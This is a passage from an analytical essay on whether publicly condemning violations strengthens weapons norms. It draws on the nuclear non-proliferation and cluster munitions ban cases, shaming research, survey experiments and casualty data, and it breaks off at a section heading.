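B knows that E may be hiding something, so it can't treat E's silence as proof that A is innocent. When Carnegie and Carson remove uncertainty about A's wishes and E's strength from the model, hiding never works, because B can infer what A has done. Hiding requires B to trust A considerably at the start, and probably uses up that trust. Carnegie and Carson reason that if the game were repeated and B received some information from other sources, B would gradually stop trusting E's silence and would arm. An inspectorate that had to report everything would avoid this problem, but it would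 also publicize the violations most likely to spread.

Carnegie and Carson leave pessimism, which is half of their argument, out of the model by assuming that the value a state gets from keeping the rule does not depend on how many others keep it. The formal result therefore depends only on the threat mechanism, and the evidence for pessimism has to come from the historical cases.

### Thirteen nuclear programmes

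Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on American policy towards secret nuclear weapons programmes after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allows only five states to have such weapons. They used declassified documents to find out whether American officials thought each violator would give way, and whether they expected other states to follow its example. They then checked whether the United States had shared what it knew or kept it quiet.

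All thirteen cases fit the prediction. The United States concealed or played down the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq, because officials expected these programmes to continue and feared that other states would copy them. It also expected Argentina and Brazil to persist, but publicized their programmes because it saw little risk that others would follow. It publicized the programmes of Algeria, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan and, after 1990, Iraq because it thought it could stop them.

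Israel is the clearest case of a country hiding a weapon. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, thought it impossible to make Israel give it up, and wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". When Prime Minister Golda Meir visited Washington that September, the two governments agreed to keep Israel's status secret.

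American officials gave reasons that match both mechanisms. They feared that Egypt and Syria might ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that Arab states might later seek weapons of their own. A State Department memo also warned that if Israel's capability became known, other countries able to build nuclear weapons would be more likely to do so and less likely to sign the new treaty. Officials did not expect the secret to hold completely, but they hoped enough doubt would remain to delay other countries by at least five to ten years. The story reached the *New York Times* in 1970.

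The United States had plenty of leverage over South Korea. After discovering the programme in 1975, it threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid and made loans for the Korean nuclear industry conditional on South Korea joining the treaty. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. Carnegie and Carson count this as publicity, but much of it took place in quiet talks with possible suppliers and through authorized leaks to newspapers, because the United States did not want to criticize an ally officially. South Korea's retreat is therefore better evidence that pressure from a powerful ally works than that public condemnation does.

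"Hiding" also covers cases where the act itself was public. Everybody knew that India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but India called the test peaceful, and American officials kept quiet about their belief that weapons would follow.

The United States may instead have kept quiet to protect its friends. Carnegie and Carson reply that neither India nor Iraq was an ally, though they concede that this explanation has some force for Pakistan. They also consider whether Washington kept quiet to avoid looking weak, but point out that it publicized the Argentine and Brazilian programmes without expecting to stop them.

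The documents are good evidence of what American officials believed, but not of whether they were right, because nobody knows how many states would have armed themselves if the United States had exposed Israel in 1969. Exposure can also have effects the theory does not cover. In Brazil's case, American pressure angered Brazil and Argentina so much that they put aside a dispute over water resources and began cooperating on nuclear technology.

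An enforcer can keep a violation secret only if others do not already know about it. Secrecy is realistic for a reactor in a desert, but much less so for cluster munitions, whose remnants villagers can film on their phones. The pessimism and threat mechanisms could still operate with cluster munitions, but no government could prevent them by staying silent.

### An invented example with ten states

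In a made-up example that is not from Carnegie and Carson, ten states have agreed not to use a weapon, but two use it in secret. Each of the other eight would use it too if it knew of enough violators. The most easily tempted would do so after learning of two, the next after three, and so on up to nine for the last.

While the two violations stay secret, the other eight states keep the rule. If somebody publishes the violations and does nothing else, the most easily tempted of the eight breaks the rule too. Three known violators are enough to tempt the next state, and so on until all ten have broken the rule.

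Now suppose that strong condemnation accompanies publication and raises every state's threshold by one. The most easily tempted state now needs to know of three violators before it breaks the rule too. It knows of only two, so it complies, as do the other seven. Small differences in what other states know and how they react can therefore determine whether two states break a rule or ten do.

Carnegie and Carson could accept all of this arithmetic, and so could the supporters of condemnation. The two sides would disagree about how much condemnation raises the thresholds and whether it does so in time. Supporters expect a general outcry to raise them substantially. Carnegie and Carson would ask whether the outcry is strong enough for the number of violations it reveals. If an eleventh state had joined the agreement and was also using the weapon in secret, the same condemnation would fail. Three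 known violators would be enough to lead the most easily tempted state to break the rule, even at its higher threshold, and eventually all eleven would break it.

Condemnation can be useful without reaching every state. If it raises the thresholds of all except the most easily tempted state, that state becomes the third violator, but the next now needs to see four violators before it follows, so the violations stop spreading. Secrecy offers no such partial protection, because if the secret leaks before anybody has organized a response, the eight states learn of the violations without hearing them condemned.

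Realists would reject the set-up because they think a state's own need for the weapon matters far more than the number of violators. Terman would question the assumption that condemnation raises every state's threshold, because she thinks some states would resent the condemnation and their thresholds could fall.

### Friends and rivals

Terman combines cross-national data, survey experiments and case studies. Her main source on governments is the Universal Periodic Review, which is useful here because friends and rivals criticize the same state in the same forum. In *The shamer's dilemma*, a review of Terman's book, Conley Tyler (2026) explains that Terman examined the criticisms states made there and how the targets responded.

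Governments depend on one another for trade, security and esteem. Terman argues that criticism from a partner can influence a government because the partner could withdraw some of these benefits. It is also more believable, since the partner has something to lose by speaking. A rival has less to withdraw and obviously wants to damage the accused government's reputation, so that government can dismiss the charge fairly easily.

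The same relationships determine who speaks. Governments usually criticize a partner only when they care strongly about the norm, because doing so is risky, and they do it gently, but criticizing a rival has strategic advantages whatever a government thinks of the norm. In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman mentions a resolution that the American senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2014 to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China proposed renaming the American embassy's address in Beijing "Snowden Street". Terman concludes that condemnation is most common where it is least likely to help.

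Friendly governments tend to ask for less, so a government may accept a friend's criticism because it was mild, not because a friend made it. To compare friends with other critics fairly, researchers need criticisms that demand the same thing. A government may also give a conciliatory answer in a UN review without changing how its police behave.

Terman's best-known example of backlash, in which condemnation provokes defiance or harsher conduct, is Uganda. A 2009 bill there proposed severe penalties for homosexuality, including death in some versions. Western governments condemned it, and some suspended aid. She told CISAC, in *State shaming often ineffective*, that this response turned the bill into a symbol of national independence. Parliament passed it unanimously, and President Yoweri Museveni, who reportedly wanted a more moderate solution, signed it in front of the international media.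 The constitutional court later annulled the law because too few members of parliament had been present for the vote.

Uganda's politicians had proposed the bill before the condemnation, so the backlash can explain at most why it passed and why Museveni signed it so publicly. Most of the critics were donors with a lot of leverage, so a valuable relationship was evidently not enough to make condemnation work. Terman expects condemnation to work best when it comes from a strong ally and both sides already accept the norm.

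### What the experiments found

Experiments can separate the effect of criticism from that of other events at the time. Researchers tell a random selection of people that foreigners have criticized their government, then compare their views with those of people who were not told. These experiments measure opinion, so at most they show whether the public would support defiance, not whether the government would defy its critics.

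Experiments on foreign criticism have had conflicting results. In some of the earlier experiments that Gruffydd-Jones (2026) reviews in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, foreign criticism made people more critical of their government's conduct and more favourable to reform. In others, including Terman's and a 2022 experiment by Greenhill and Reiter, it made people more supportive of their government or of the criticised policy. One recent experiment found that criticism from outside Israel made Israelis less supportive of efforts to improve Palestinians' human rights.

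Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, obtained the most encouraging results. They asked national samples in the United States to imagine that the country had rejoined the Paris climate agreement and promised to cut carbon emissions by 25 percent. They varied whether the country kept the promise, whether foreign countries criticized it, which countries did so, and how the government replied. Criticism increased support for keeping the promise when the government had made some progress but fallen short, and had little effect when the government had done nothing or everything it had promised. An apology substantially reduced the effect of the criticism, while defiance did little to protect the government.

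Tingley and Tomz also found that allies were not significantly more effective critics than other countries, which seems to contradict Terman. The two findings are compatible if a country's relationship with its critic matters mainly to officials, who, unlike survey respondents, have to think about things like next year's arms deliveries.

Spektor, Mignozzetti and Fasolin (2022) had good reason to expect backlash in Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro's government was facing foreign criticism over the destruction of the Amazon. In *Nationalist Backlash Against Foreign Climate Shaming*, they surveyed nationally representative samples and found that strongly nationalist people were more likely than others to reject the criticism. But these nationalists showed little support for outright defiance, whoever the critic was and whatever the message. In New Security Beat's *Does Foreign Climate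 Shaming Lead to Nationalist Backlash?*, the researchers explain that people who reject criticism question the critic's motives, while people who defy it want their country to continue the offending behaviour. The vast majority of nationalists rejected the criticism without defying it.

This distinction probably explains some of the disagreement. A researcher who counts irritation with foreigners as backlash will find backlash more often than one who looks for a commitment to keep breaking the rule. Only such a commitment would be of much concern to people trying to protect a norm.

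Gruffydd-Jones suspected a problem with the method of the earlier experiments, which gave people criticism to read whether or not they would have looked at it in ordinary life. He asked Chinese internet users whether they would choose to read a story about American criticism of their government's early response to COVID-19. In the plan he registered beforehand, he mainly expected nationalists to be keener to read it, but they were less keen.

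The criticism had little effect on people who wanted to read it, but those who did not became significantly more positive about their government and country, although hardly more satisfied with the government's handling of COVID-19. Backlash may therefore depend on whether criticism reaches people who would rather avoid it. A government can expose these people to criticism by putting it on the front page. *Global Times*, a hawkish state-owned tabloid in China, has published more than a hundred stories about American criticism of the country's human rights over twenty years.

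Researchers have also begun to study the shaming of states that defy court judgments. *Does shaming make non-compliance with international court rulings costlier?* (2025) examines the question for China. Earlier research suggests that criticism can reduce public support for breaking international law.

Together, these experiments do not support a general claim that condemnation backfires. They give governments reason to consider the audience before speaking, especially when the accused government controls the press and would welcome the quarrel.

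### From human rights to weapons

Most of this evidence is about human rights, and the rest is about climate policy and a pandemic. Tingley and Tomz warn against applying findings from one field to another, because the gains and losses from compliance differ. Some of the differences make condemnation look more promising for weapons, and others make it look less so.

Carnegie and Carson point out that human rights violations often pose little threat to other states. Jailing dissidents in one country does not make its neighbours less safe, so they have no defensive reason to jail their own. But learning that a neighbour has rockets that are forbidden could well make them want rockets too. Publicity about weapons can set off the threat mechanism as well as pessimism, so findings from research on human rights may understate the danger that publicity will backfire.

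Demands about weapons, however, are usually less dangerous for rulers. A leader who depends on censorship and secret police may fall if he gives them up, so he has a strong motive to turn the public against foreign critics. Giving up cluster munitions in peacetime rarely puts a ruler's position at risk. But during a war, a government may believe that its survival depends on every weapon it has, and its citizens may agree.

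Terman's point about friends probably carries over best, since arms suppliers and military allies can withhold a great deal. Their reluctance to criticize probably carries over too, as the reservations that four American allies entered at Dubrovnik suggest. Her condition about shared norms is harder to apply. A government outside the ban may reject the rule against cluster munitions but accept the older rule against attacking civilians, so it may take a critic who relies on the older rule more seriously.

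### Condemnation for onlookers

Supporters can accept much of Terman's evidence and still defend condemnation. Adler-Nissen's comparison of condemnation to the public scaffold implies that its purpose is to influence onlookers. If so, a target's defiance does not prove that it failed. In her review, Conley Tyler agrees that condemning an enemy seldom changes its behaviour, but thinks that governments must sometimes do it anyway to affirm a norm such as the prohibition of genocide. She suggests pressuring the violator's partners instead when the aim is to change behaviour.

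The South China Sea ruling offers some support for this reply. China has not complied, but the National Maritime Foundation's *The South China Sea Award China Could Have Absorbed* argues that its refusal has hurt it strategically. China wanted to settle the matter with each neighbour separately, but its outright rejection of the ruling made it easier for other governments to treat the dispute as a general test of maritime law. A significant group of them have publicly called on China to comply. Calling for compliance takes little effort, though, and these governments may have been worried about China's power for other reasons.

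According to *Does defiance work?* (2026), a study of naming and shaming involving Japan and China, a government's defiance can also change opinion in foreign countries in ways that weaken further pressure on it. Condemnation may affect the countries that issue it, too. In Bassan-Nygate's first experiment, Americans who learned that their government had criticized another country became modestly more willing to support human rights violations in the United States. She discusses a possible explanation from psychology, that people who feel they have acted morally give themselves more leeway afterwards.

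The onlooker argument works better against Terman than against Carnegie and Carson, whose own theory is about onlookers. Supporters of condemnation think other governments learn from a publicized violation that the act is disgraceful, while Carnegie and Carson think they may learn that it is common or that they need to arm. The relevant evidence is what those governments do afterwards, such as whether they buy the weapon, copy the violation or tighten their own rules, rather than how the target responds. Price observes that no other government was eager to follow Syria's use of gas, which is evidence of this kind, although a realist would reply that few of them had any use for gas anyway.

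## Whether condemnation changed conduct on cluster munitions before 2022

Governments used cluster munitions heavily before the 2008 ban, and some kept using them afterwards despite loud condemnation. This makes cluster munitions the best available test of whether condemnation changes conduct. The test was easier before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, because few countries that had joined the ban faced a serious threat from another state.

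### Why the weapon escaped a ban in the 1970s

During the Vietnam War the United States dropped large numbers of cluster bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. The American pacifist David Dellinger, who visited North Vietnam in late 1966, wrote that he saw the bombs everywhere he went. Eric Prokosch quotes him in the foreword to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), a history of the cluster munitions ban. By Dellinger's account, a "mother bomb" released 300 smaller ones, each of which threw out 150 steel pellets, 45,000 in all. The pellets bounced off concrete and steel, so the weapon was useless against bridges but deadly to people nearby.

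In talks that began in 1974, seven states led by Sweden pushed for bans on both cluster munitions and napalm. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), completed in October 1980, restricted napalm and other incendiary weapons but not cluster munitions. Rosert (2018), in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, attributes the difference largely to how much attention each weapon got.

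She went through the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* from 1945 to 1980 and found about seven times as much attention to napalm as to cluster munitions. The papers carried eight times as many statements shaming somebody for using, making or selling napalm, and 14 times as many reports of protests and other public actions against it.

During the Korean War, newspapers mentioned napalm almost daily in neutral reports of the fighting, but the first criticism appeared only after about a year. Churches and letter writers took up the issue only after almost two years, when an article described in detail a person burned by napalm. So when the United States used napalm in Vietnam, the public already knew what it was, and protesters quickly adopted it as a cause. Rosert found no mention of cluster munitions in reports of the anti-war demonstrations. Critics called cluster munitions destructive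 and indiscriminate but seldom described the wounds they caused, whereas everyone could imagine being burned.

The protests had mostly died down by the time diplomats negotiated. Sweden's group met resistance over cluster munitions and in 1976 turned to weapons on which agreement looked more likely. At the preparatory conference that followed, only Mexico still wanted to ban cluster munitions. Norway, which would lead the successful effort thirty years later, had left the group. Delegates almost never shamed one another during the negotiations, but they often cited the public's revulsion at napalm. In one account that Rosert quotes, the memory of the Vietnam protests and the persistence of Sweden's group "shamed the U.S., and maybe the Soviet Union too, into a concession". If that account is right, condemnation influenced a rule years after most of the protests had ended.

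Rosert disputes the realist suspicion that governments restricted napalm because they no longer needed it. Rosert notes that the United States had used both napalm and cluster munitions on a massive scale in Vietnam, and that opponents of a ban presented studies showing that incendiaries worked better than other weapons. But governments conceded little, since the napalm rule mainly restricts use near civilians and lets armies keep the weapon. Sweden's group also lost interest in cluster munitions after meeting resistance, so the military value of these munitions may explain part of what Rosert attributes to attention.

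### Lebanon and the Oslo Process

Press attention to cluster munitions peaked in 1978, when news broke that Israel had used American-supplied ones against civilian targets in Lebanon. No further events sustained the coverage, and it soon faded. In July and August 2006, Israel again used cluster munitions in Lebanon. This time a ban followed within two and a half years, and 94 countries had signed it by 4 December 2008, according to Corsi's *Towards Peace Through Legal Innovation*. The 2006 strikes were on a very large scale, but that was not the only difference between the two cases.

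The movement to ban cluster munitions began before the 2006 war in Lebanon, and campaigners already had an organisation that could make use of news from the war. According to the EU consortium's teaching unit, several groups and the ICRC had called for a moratorium after NATO's Kosovo campaign of 1999. Campaigners launched the Cluster Munition Coalition in November 2003, months after the invasion of Iraq, and Handicap International called for a global ban in February 2005. Belgium banned the weapon in May 2006 and Norway suspended its use the same month, both before the war began.

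Condemnation of Israel's cluster munition strikes in Lebanon in 2006 sped up the movement to ban the weapons. Jan Egeland, then the UN's humanitarian chief, called the strikes "completely immoral" because most of them came in the last three days, when a ceasefire was in sight. In October, 30 states proposed negotiating a protocol on cluster munitions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). CCW member states refused in November. *Role of the European Union in the Processes to Ban Cluster Munitions* (Vlaskamp, 2010) describes the Oslo Process, the series of conferences that produced the treaty banning the weapons, as a reaction to that failure.

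Field data influenced what the treaty banned more than condemnation did. Norway and other governments paid for independent research, which Borrie, whose book Norway also funded, considers important in changing how diplomats discussed the weapon. The organisers framed the problem as weapons that cause "unacceptable harm", which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted an exception. A government that accepted this principle but wanted to keep a modern submunition had to prove that it almost never failed, as claimed. The 2007 findings from Lebanon made that very difficult, so the government had to either give up the weapon or publicly abandon the principle. Australia, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were in roughly this position, and all eventually ratified. If the failure rate in Lebanon had been as low as claimed, the same condemnation would probably have led to a ban on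 old types only.

The campaign against cluster munitions used the landmine campaign's method, this time with Norway, Austria, New Zealand, Mexico, Ireland and, at first, Peru as the lead states. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, argues that both campaigns moved questions about the use of force from a closed circle of commanders and diplomats to the public. In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) notes that both also won over many governments quickly, despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China. Erickson, in *Changing History*, credits the landmine coalition with making the later treaties easier.

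Rosert also argued that the earlier rules on napalm and landmines delayed a rule on cluster munitions, according to HSFK's *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a summary of her dissertation. The two claims are compatible, because campaigners busy with landmines in the 1990s had little time for other weapons. Once they had won the landmine treaty, they could use it as a model for one on cluster munitions.

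### Thailand in 2011

The first confirmed use after the treaty took effect involved two states that had not joined it. Thai and Cambodian troops fought near the Preah Vihear temple from 4 to 7 February 2011, and on 10 February Cambodia's mine action centre reported evidence of Thai cluster munitions. Campaigners who visited two days later photographed unexploded submunitions, including some at a police base where one had exploded in a policeman's hand, killing two people and injuring seven. Four of the injured independently picked out the M46 from pictures. In April a team from Norwegian People's Aid found submunitions in five areas. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *CMC condemns Thai use of cluster munitions in Cambodia* (2011) set out this evidence on 6 April.

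The next day, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called the matter very serious "if these reports are true" and said that Norway condemned all use of cluster munitions, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Norway condemns use of cluster munitions* (2011). Other governments made public statements and private approaches, and some supported fact-finding missions.

Thai officials gave several different accounts within a few days. On 5 April the ambassador in Geneva told campaigners that Thailand had fired DPICM artillery shells in self-defence. The Cambodia Daily reported that other officials tried to deny his remarks. General Prawit Wongsuwan, the defence minister, said, "No cluster bombs here. We have strictly complied with international laws banning their use" (ScandAsia's *Cluster Bomb Claim Denied*). AFP's *Thailand admits controversial weapon use* (2011) reported that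 on 7 April the army and the foreign ministry admitted using DPICM but insisted that these were not cluster munitions. The shells burst into bomblets, and Liang points out in *Thailand Accused of Cluster Munitions Use* that the American defence department had listed them as cluster munitions in 2004.

These answers fit the theory of stigma rather well. Prawit claimed to be obeying a ban his country had never joined. The army acknowledged the shells but objected to the name, which makes little sense unless the name was damaging. By June, Thailand was telling the treaty's members that it "fully understands the concerns raised".

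Conduct also changed somewhat. The *Bangkok Post*, citing an army source, reported that the army had suspended use of the guns and shells involved. Fighting resumed on 22 April, and the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor records no use of cluster munitions in that round. This is modest evidence of restraint, since the army was fighting the same enemy on the same border and presumably still had the shells.

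The change was limited. Thailand's foreign minister told the Security Council in February 2011 that his government was "seriously considering" joining the ban, but it never joined. In 2018 an officer said that the army had moved its cluster munitions to a training stockpile years earlier, a claim outsiders could not check. Thailand had also said in 2008 that it did not intend to use them. There is no record of Thai use between 2011 and 2022, but Thailand fought no comparable border war in those years, and when it fought one in 2025, it used cluster munitions again.

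### Syria from 2012

Syria's government received far more condemnation than Thailand's but changed its conduct far less. Researchers had recorded at least 674 cluster munition attacks in Syria by mid-2019, and 3,262 casualties from attacks and remnants between 2012 and 2017, according to Hunt. The government continued its denials, and the UN General Assembly kept condemning the attacks in its yearly resolutions on Syria.

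The last recorded attack took place near Aleppo on 14 March 2021, almost nine years after the first videos. By then the front lines had barely moved for a year, which explains the end of the attacks better than condemnation does. The governments that condemned Syria had little left to withhold from it. Syria depended on Russia for weapons and Security Council votes, and Russia, which also used cluster munitions in Syria, had no wish to stop the attacks.

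Supporters of condemnation would point to its effect on other governments. Support for the General Assembly's yearly resolution promoting the ban rose from 139 states in 2015 to 146 in 2021, when China voted for it for the first time and only Russia voted against. But voting is easy, and use of the weapon is more direct evidence. Between 2012 and 2020, attackers used cluster munitions not only in Syria but also in Sudan, South Sudan, Ukraine, Yemen, Libya and Azerbaijan. Carnegie and Carson might see this as a known violation encouraging others. The simpler explanation is that governments at war fired what they had, and the attacks in Sudan began in the same year as Syria's. Under either explanation, the outcry over Syria did not deter these attackers.

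### Yemen and the American bombs

Condemnation of cluster munition use in Yemen extended to governments that supplied the weapons. Saudi Arabia and its partners began bombing Houthi forces there on 26 March 2015. Their bombs included the CBU-105, made by the American company Textron, which releases canisters that release submunitions called skeets. The skeets use infrared sensors to find vehicles. Textron marketed the weapon as reliable. American law allowed the export of cluster munitions only if no more than 1 percent of the submunitions failed, so any dud in Yemen was a legal embarrassment for Washington as well as a danger to Yemenis. On 16 May 2015, Human Rights Watch photographed a skeet beside the main road from Sanaa to Saada, about 250 metres from a village.

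Over the following year, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the UN and others reported harm to civilians. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2016) says it repeatedly called on the Saudi-led forces to stop. Saudi Arabia denied using cluster bombs.

On 27 May 2016, *Foreign Policy* reported that the White House had stopped transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch (2016) confirmed this independently within a week. An official told AFP that the administration was aware of reports about the weapon's use in Yemen (*US blocks cluster-bomb sales to Saudis*, 2016). The administration had not announced the decision. John Hudson, the reporter who broke the story after a tip from Congress, believed that it had meant to keep the decision private (The World, 2016).

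Why the White House singled out this weapon is partly guesswork. In WGBH's *When the White House said no to the Saudis* (2016), Hudson suggested embarrassment, calling the Saudi use of the CBU-105 "probably the most glaring and maybe the most embarrassing use of weapons". Human Rights Watch saw a sign that the 2008 treaty was influencing states outside it.

The United States did not announce that it was holding back cluster munitions from Saudi Arabia. This suggests that officials really were uncomfortable with the weapon, since a government that only wanted credit for a gesture would have publicised the decision, though secrecy also spared them a public quarrel with an ally. A sceptic can still point out that Saudi Arabia had bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of American weapons in ten years, and that the United States held back one type. Some Yemenis similarly said they cared less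 about one kind of bomb than about ending the war.

Congress was divided. In June 2016 the House of Representatives rejected a proposal to bar such transfers, by 216 votes to 204.

On 30 August Textron told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it would stop making the weapon "in light of reduced orders". It added that it had relied on foreign sales, which needed approval from both the administration and Congress, and that the "current political environment" had made this approval hard to get. Production was to end by March 2017. The Arms Control Association's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* links that environment to the hold on Saudi transfers.

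This is the clearest chain of causes in the history of the weapon's stigma. Researchers publicised the harm, the administration stopped a sale, and a few months later the manufacturer, Textron, cited the difficulty of getting sales approved as a reason for closing its production line. Textron gave this reason in a filing, and a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in one, so it deserves some weight, though Textron did not mention Yemen or the treaty. The company also had ordinary commercial reasons, since the closure was part of a wider plan to cut costs and orders may have been falling before the sale was stopped.

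Textron was the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, but its decision did not mean that the American government had turned against the weapon. In 2017 the defence department revoked a directive that would have stopped American forces, after 2018, from using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent.

The British case was similar. Amnesty International found remnants of a British-made BL755 cluster bomb in Yemen, and in December 2016 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, told Parliament that the Saudi-led forces had dropped BL755s. Britain had exported them in the 1980s, long before it joined the ban. Saudi Arabia announced the same day that it would stop using the BL755. The promise covered only that ageing type, and cluster munition use in Yemen continued into 2017, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor.

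The Yemen case therefore supports Terman's argument that a government's partners have more influence over it than its critics in general. Campaigners could not make Saudi Arabia stop, but they could embarrass the two governments whose weapons it was using. Even those governments obtained little from Saudi Arabia.

### Investors and manufacturers

Campaigners also tried to cut off the companies' funding. Between 2007 and 2021, 11 states parties passed laws that explicitly prohibit investment in cluster munitions, beginning with Belgium and ending with Italy. At least 38 states parties and signatories regard such investment as assistance, which the treaty forbids. Germany, Japan and Sweden disagree, although Sweden's government pension funds have withdrawn at least some of their money from producers. In 2018, 48 financial institutions had comprehensive policies against such investment, and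 another 62 had policies with loopholes.

Singapore Technologies Engineering, Singapore's only manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2015 that it no longer made them. Its president said one reason was that "we often get asked by the investment community" about them. This is unusually direct evidence, because Singapore has never joined the ban and the company's president was explaining his own decision. Elbit Systems, which bought Israel's last manufacturer in late 2018, also ended production.

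The evidence for other companies is weaker. The Monitor lists Textron among those that stopped production partly because of inquiries from financial institutions, but in its filing Textron cited problems with orders and government approvals. In South Korea, Hanwha's shareholders voted in September 2020 to end the company's own production by moving the work to a new affiliated company. Investors with rules against cluster munitions could then hold Hanwha's shares again, while South Korea kept its supplier.

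Financial pressure probably works best on companies that raise money internationally and earn little from the weapon. It has much less effect on state-owned manufacturers, and most of the manufacturers still advertising cluster munitions are state-owned. In June 2022 one of them, Munitions India, displayed a cluster rocket at a Paris arms fair whose rules forbade it.

### Before and after the ban

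The Monitor's 2022 survey allows a rough comparison between members of the ban and states that never signed it. (The table leaves out countries that had signed without ratifying.)

| Position by mid-2022 | States parties | States that never signed |
|---|---|---|
| Had held stockpiles | 42 | 48 |
| Had got rid of them | 37 | 1 |
| Had produced the weapon | 17 | 17 |
| Had committed to stop producing it | 17 | 1 |
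| Had used it since 1945 | 6 | 15 |
| Had used it since August 2010 | 0 | about 9 |

By 2022, members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed almost 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 178 million submunitions. Germany destroyed more than 570,000 of the munitions. Because these weapons are expensive and hard to replace, destroying them is much better evidence of commitment than a vote or a speech. But the submunitions destroyed were less than a fifth of the billion or more that the world once held. The United States alone reported more than six million cluster munitions in 2011, about four times as many as all the members had destroyed.

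The table overstates the contrast in production. The Monitor counts a country as a producer until it promises never to make the weapon again, so its list includes Türkiye, which says it has produced none since 2005. Greece, Poland and Romania have also indicated that they are not producing, and the main manufacturers in Israel, Singapore and the United States have stopped. The other nine of the 16 listed producers have shown no comparable sign of stopping.

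Comparisons with the period before 2008 are even less reliable, because much less was known then. In 2002 Human Rights Watch could name only 56 countries with stockpiles. The figure later rose to 95, largely because governments disclosed stockpiles they already had.

Self-selection explains part of the difference between the two columns. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom had most likely stopped production before joining. The informative cases on use are the six members that had used the weapon before: Colombia, France, Iraq, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Britain and France have fought several air campaigns since joining, with no confirmed use. Colombia finished destroying its stocks in 2009, while still fighting an insurgency. Iraq joined in 2013 and was soon fighting the Islamic State for control of its own cities, which looks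 like the hardest test. However, Iraq has never said when it destroyed its cluster munitions or how many it had, and it may have had none left to use.

Another explanation is that the weapon was losing its military value. Hunt notes that after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division called cluster munitions losers on the battlefield. The United States has used them only once since, in Yemen in 2009, despite years of fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. US restraint began five years before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused it, although earlier criticism may have contributed. Israel fought several wars after 2006, with no confirmed use of cluster munitions up to 2022. Both countries had precise weapons to use instead.

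Military value cannot be the whole explanation, though. The four governments that had wanted to keep their modern cluster munitions gave up even those they had recently bought. The American government still says the weapon is useful. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, says the ban may be the clearest case of a gap between the law and what armed forces accept as appropriate. If that is right, some armies gave up cluster munitions without being persuaded that they should.

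The treaty also made cluster munitions harder to buy, even for governments that had not joined it. Finland decided not to join, but said in 2008 that the ban would have an immediate effect on the international market and therefore on its own purchases. In 2013 the general staff of Greece, which had not joined either, reportedly had an intense debate about modernising its rocket ammunition because of a perceived need to choose something that complied with the treaty.

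Concern for allies' opinions is harder to separate from condemnation, since condemnation could work partly through it. In 2010 the United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and the United Kingdom, which had both joined the ban. Leaked diplomatic cables show that American officials had repeatedly tried to influence what their allies agreed to in the treaty, so they evidently expected the allies' membership to cause them trouble.

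Estonia, Finland, Poland and Romania stayed outside the ban but promised not to use cluster munitions beyond their own borders. They kept the right to use them on their own territory, where they would be most likely to need them. Limiting the promise to use abroad makes most sense as a concession to allies, who would object to the weapon on a joint operation. A government that thought the weapon was obsolete would have no need for the limit, and one that thought it was wrong would presumably not use it at home either.

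## Whether the cluster munition norm holds when states feel threatened

Most members of the ban on cluster munitions gave up the weapon when they did not expect to need it. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led governments near Russia to reconsider whether they might need it. Fighting has since broken out between Thailand and Cambodia and between Iran and Israel, and at least one side has used cluster munitions in each of the three conflicts.

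### Use and its toll

Countries outside the treaty banning cluster munitions have used them in several recent conflicts. Russia has fired old and newly developed cluster munitions in Ukraine since 2022, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), and Ukraine has used them too. Use in Myanmar has continued. In Syria, where the attacks had seemed to end in 2021, researchers recorded new ones before the Assad government fell in December 2024. Thailand used cluster munitions against Cambodia in July 2025, and Cambodia alleges two more attacks near the Preah Vihear temple that December, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Urges CCM to Condemn Thailand’s Use of Cluster Munitions*. The Israeli military accused Iran of using a cluster warhead in June 2025, and Iran used the weapon repeatedly in 2026. Three Iranian attacks on Israel killed at least eight people and injured dozens, according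 to The National.

The campaigners' *Cluster Munition Monitor* recorded 1,172 casualties worldwide in 2022, 314 in 2024 and at least 1,063 in 2025. Attacks caused 946 of the 2025 casualties and remnants caused 117, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). At least 927 of that year's casualties were in Ukraine.

These figures are minimums. The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reports about 40 attacks in Ukraine in 2024 for which nobody recorded the number of casualties. Loren Persi, who leads its casualty research, told reporters that the true total would be higher by at least hundreds, "if not thousands" (Oman Observer).

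The 2024 and 2025 counts are also not fully comparable, because the Monitor left soldiers out in 2024. Among the 2025 casualties whose status it knew, 13 percent were not civilians. Without that share, the 2025 total is still nearly three times the 2024 figure, so including soldiers explains little of the rise. Figures on children are much less reliable. Reuters reported that around two-fifths of the 2025 casualties were children, but the Monitor mentions at least 34 in its own findings, or about 3 percent. The larger share may cover only a small group whose ages were known.

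Even an accurate casualty count would be a poor measure of how well the norm holds. One missile that hits a crowded station can cause more casualties than weeks of firing at trenches, and the total now depends mostly on the course of a single war.

### Suppliers and manufacturers

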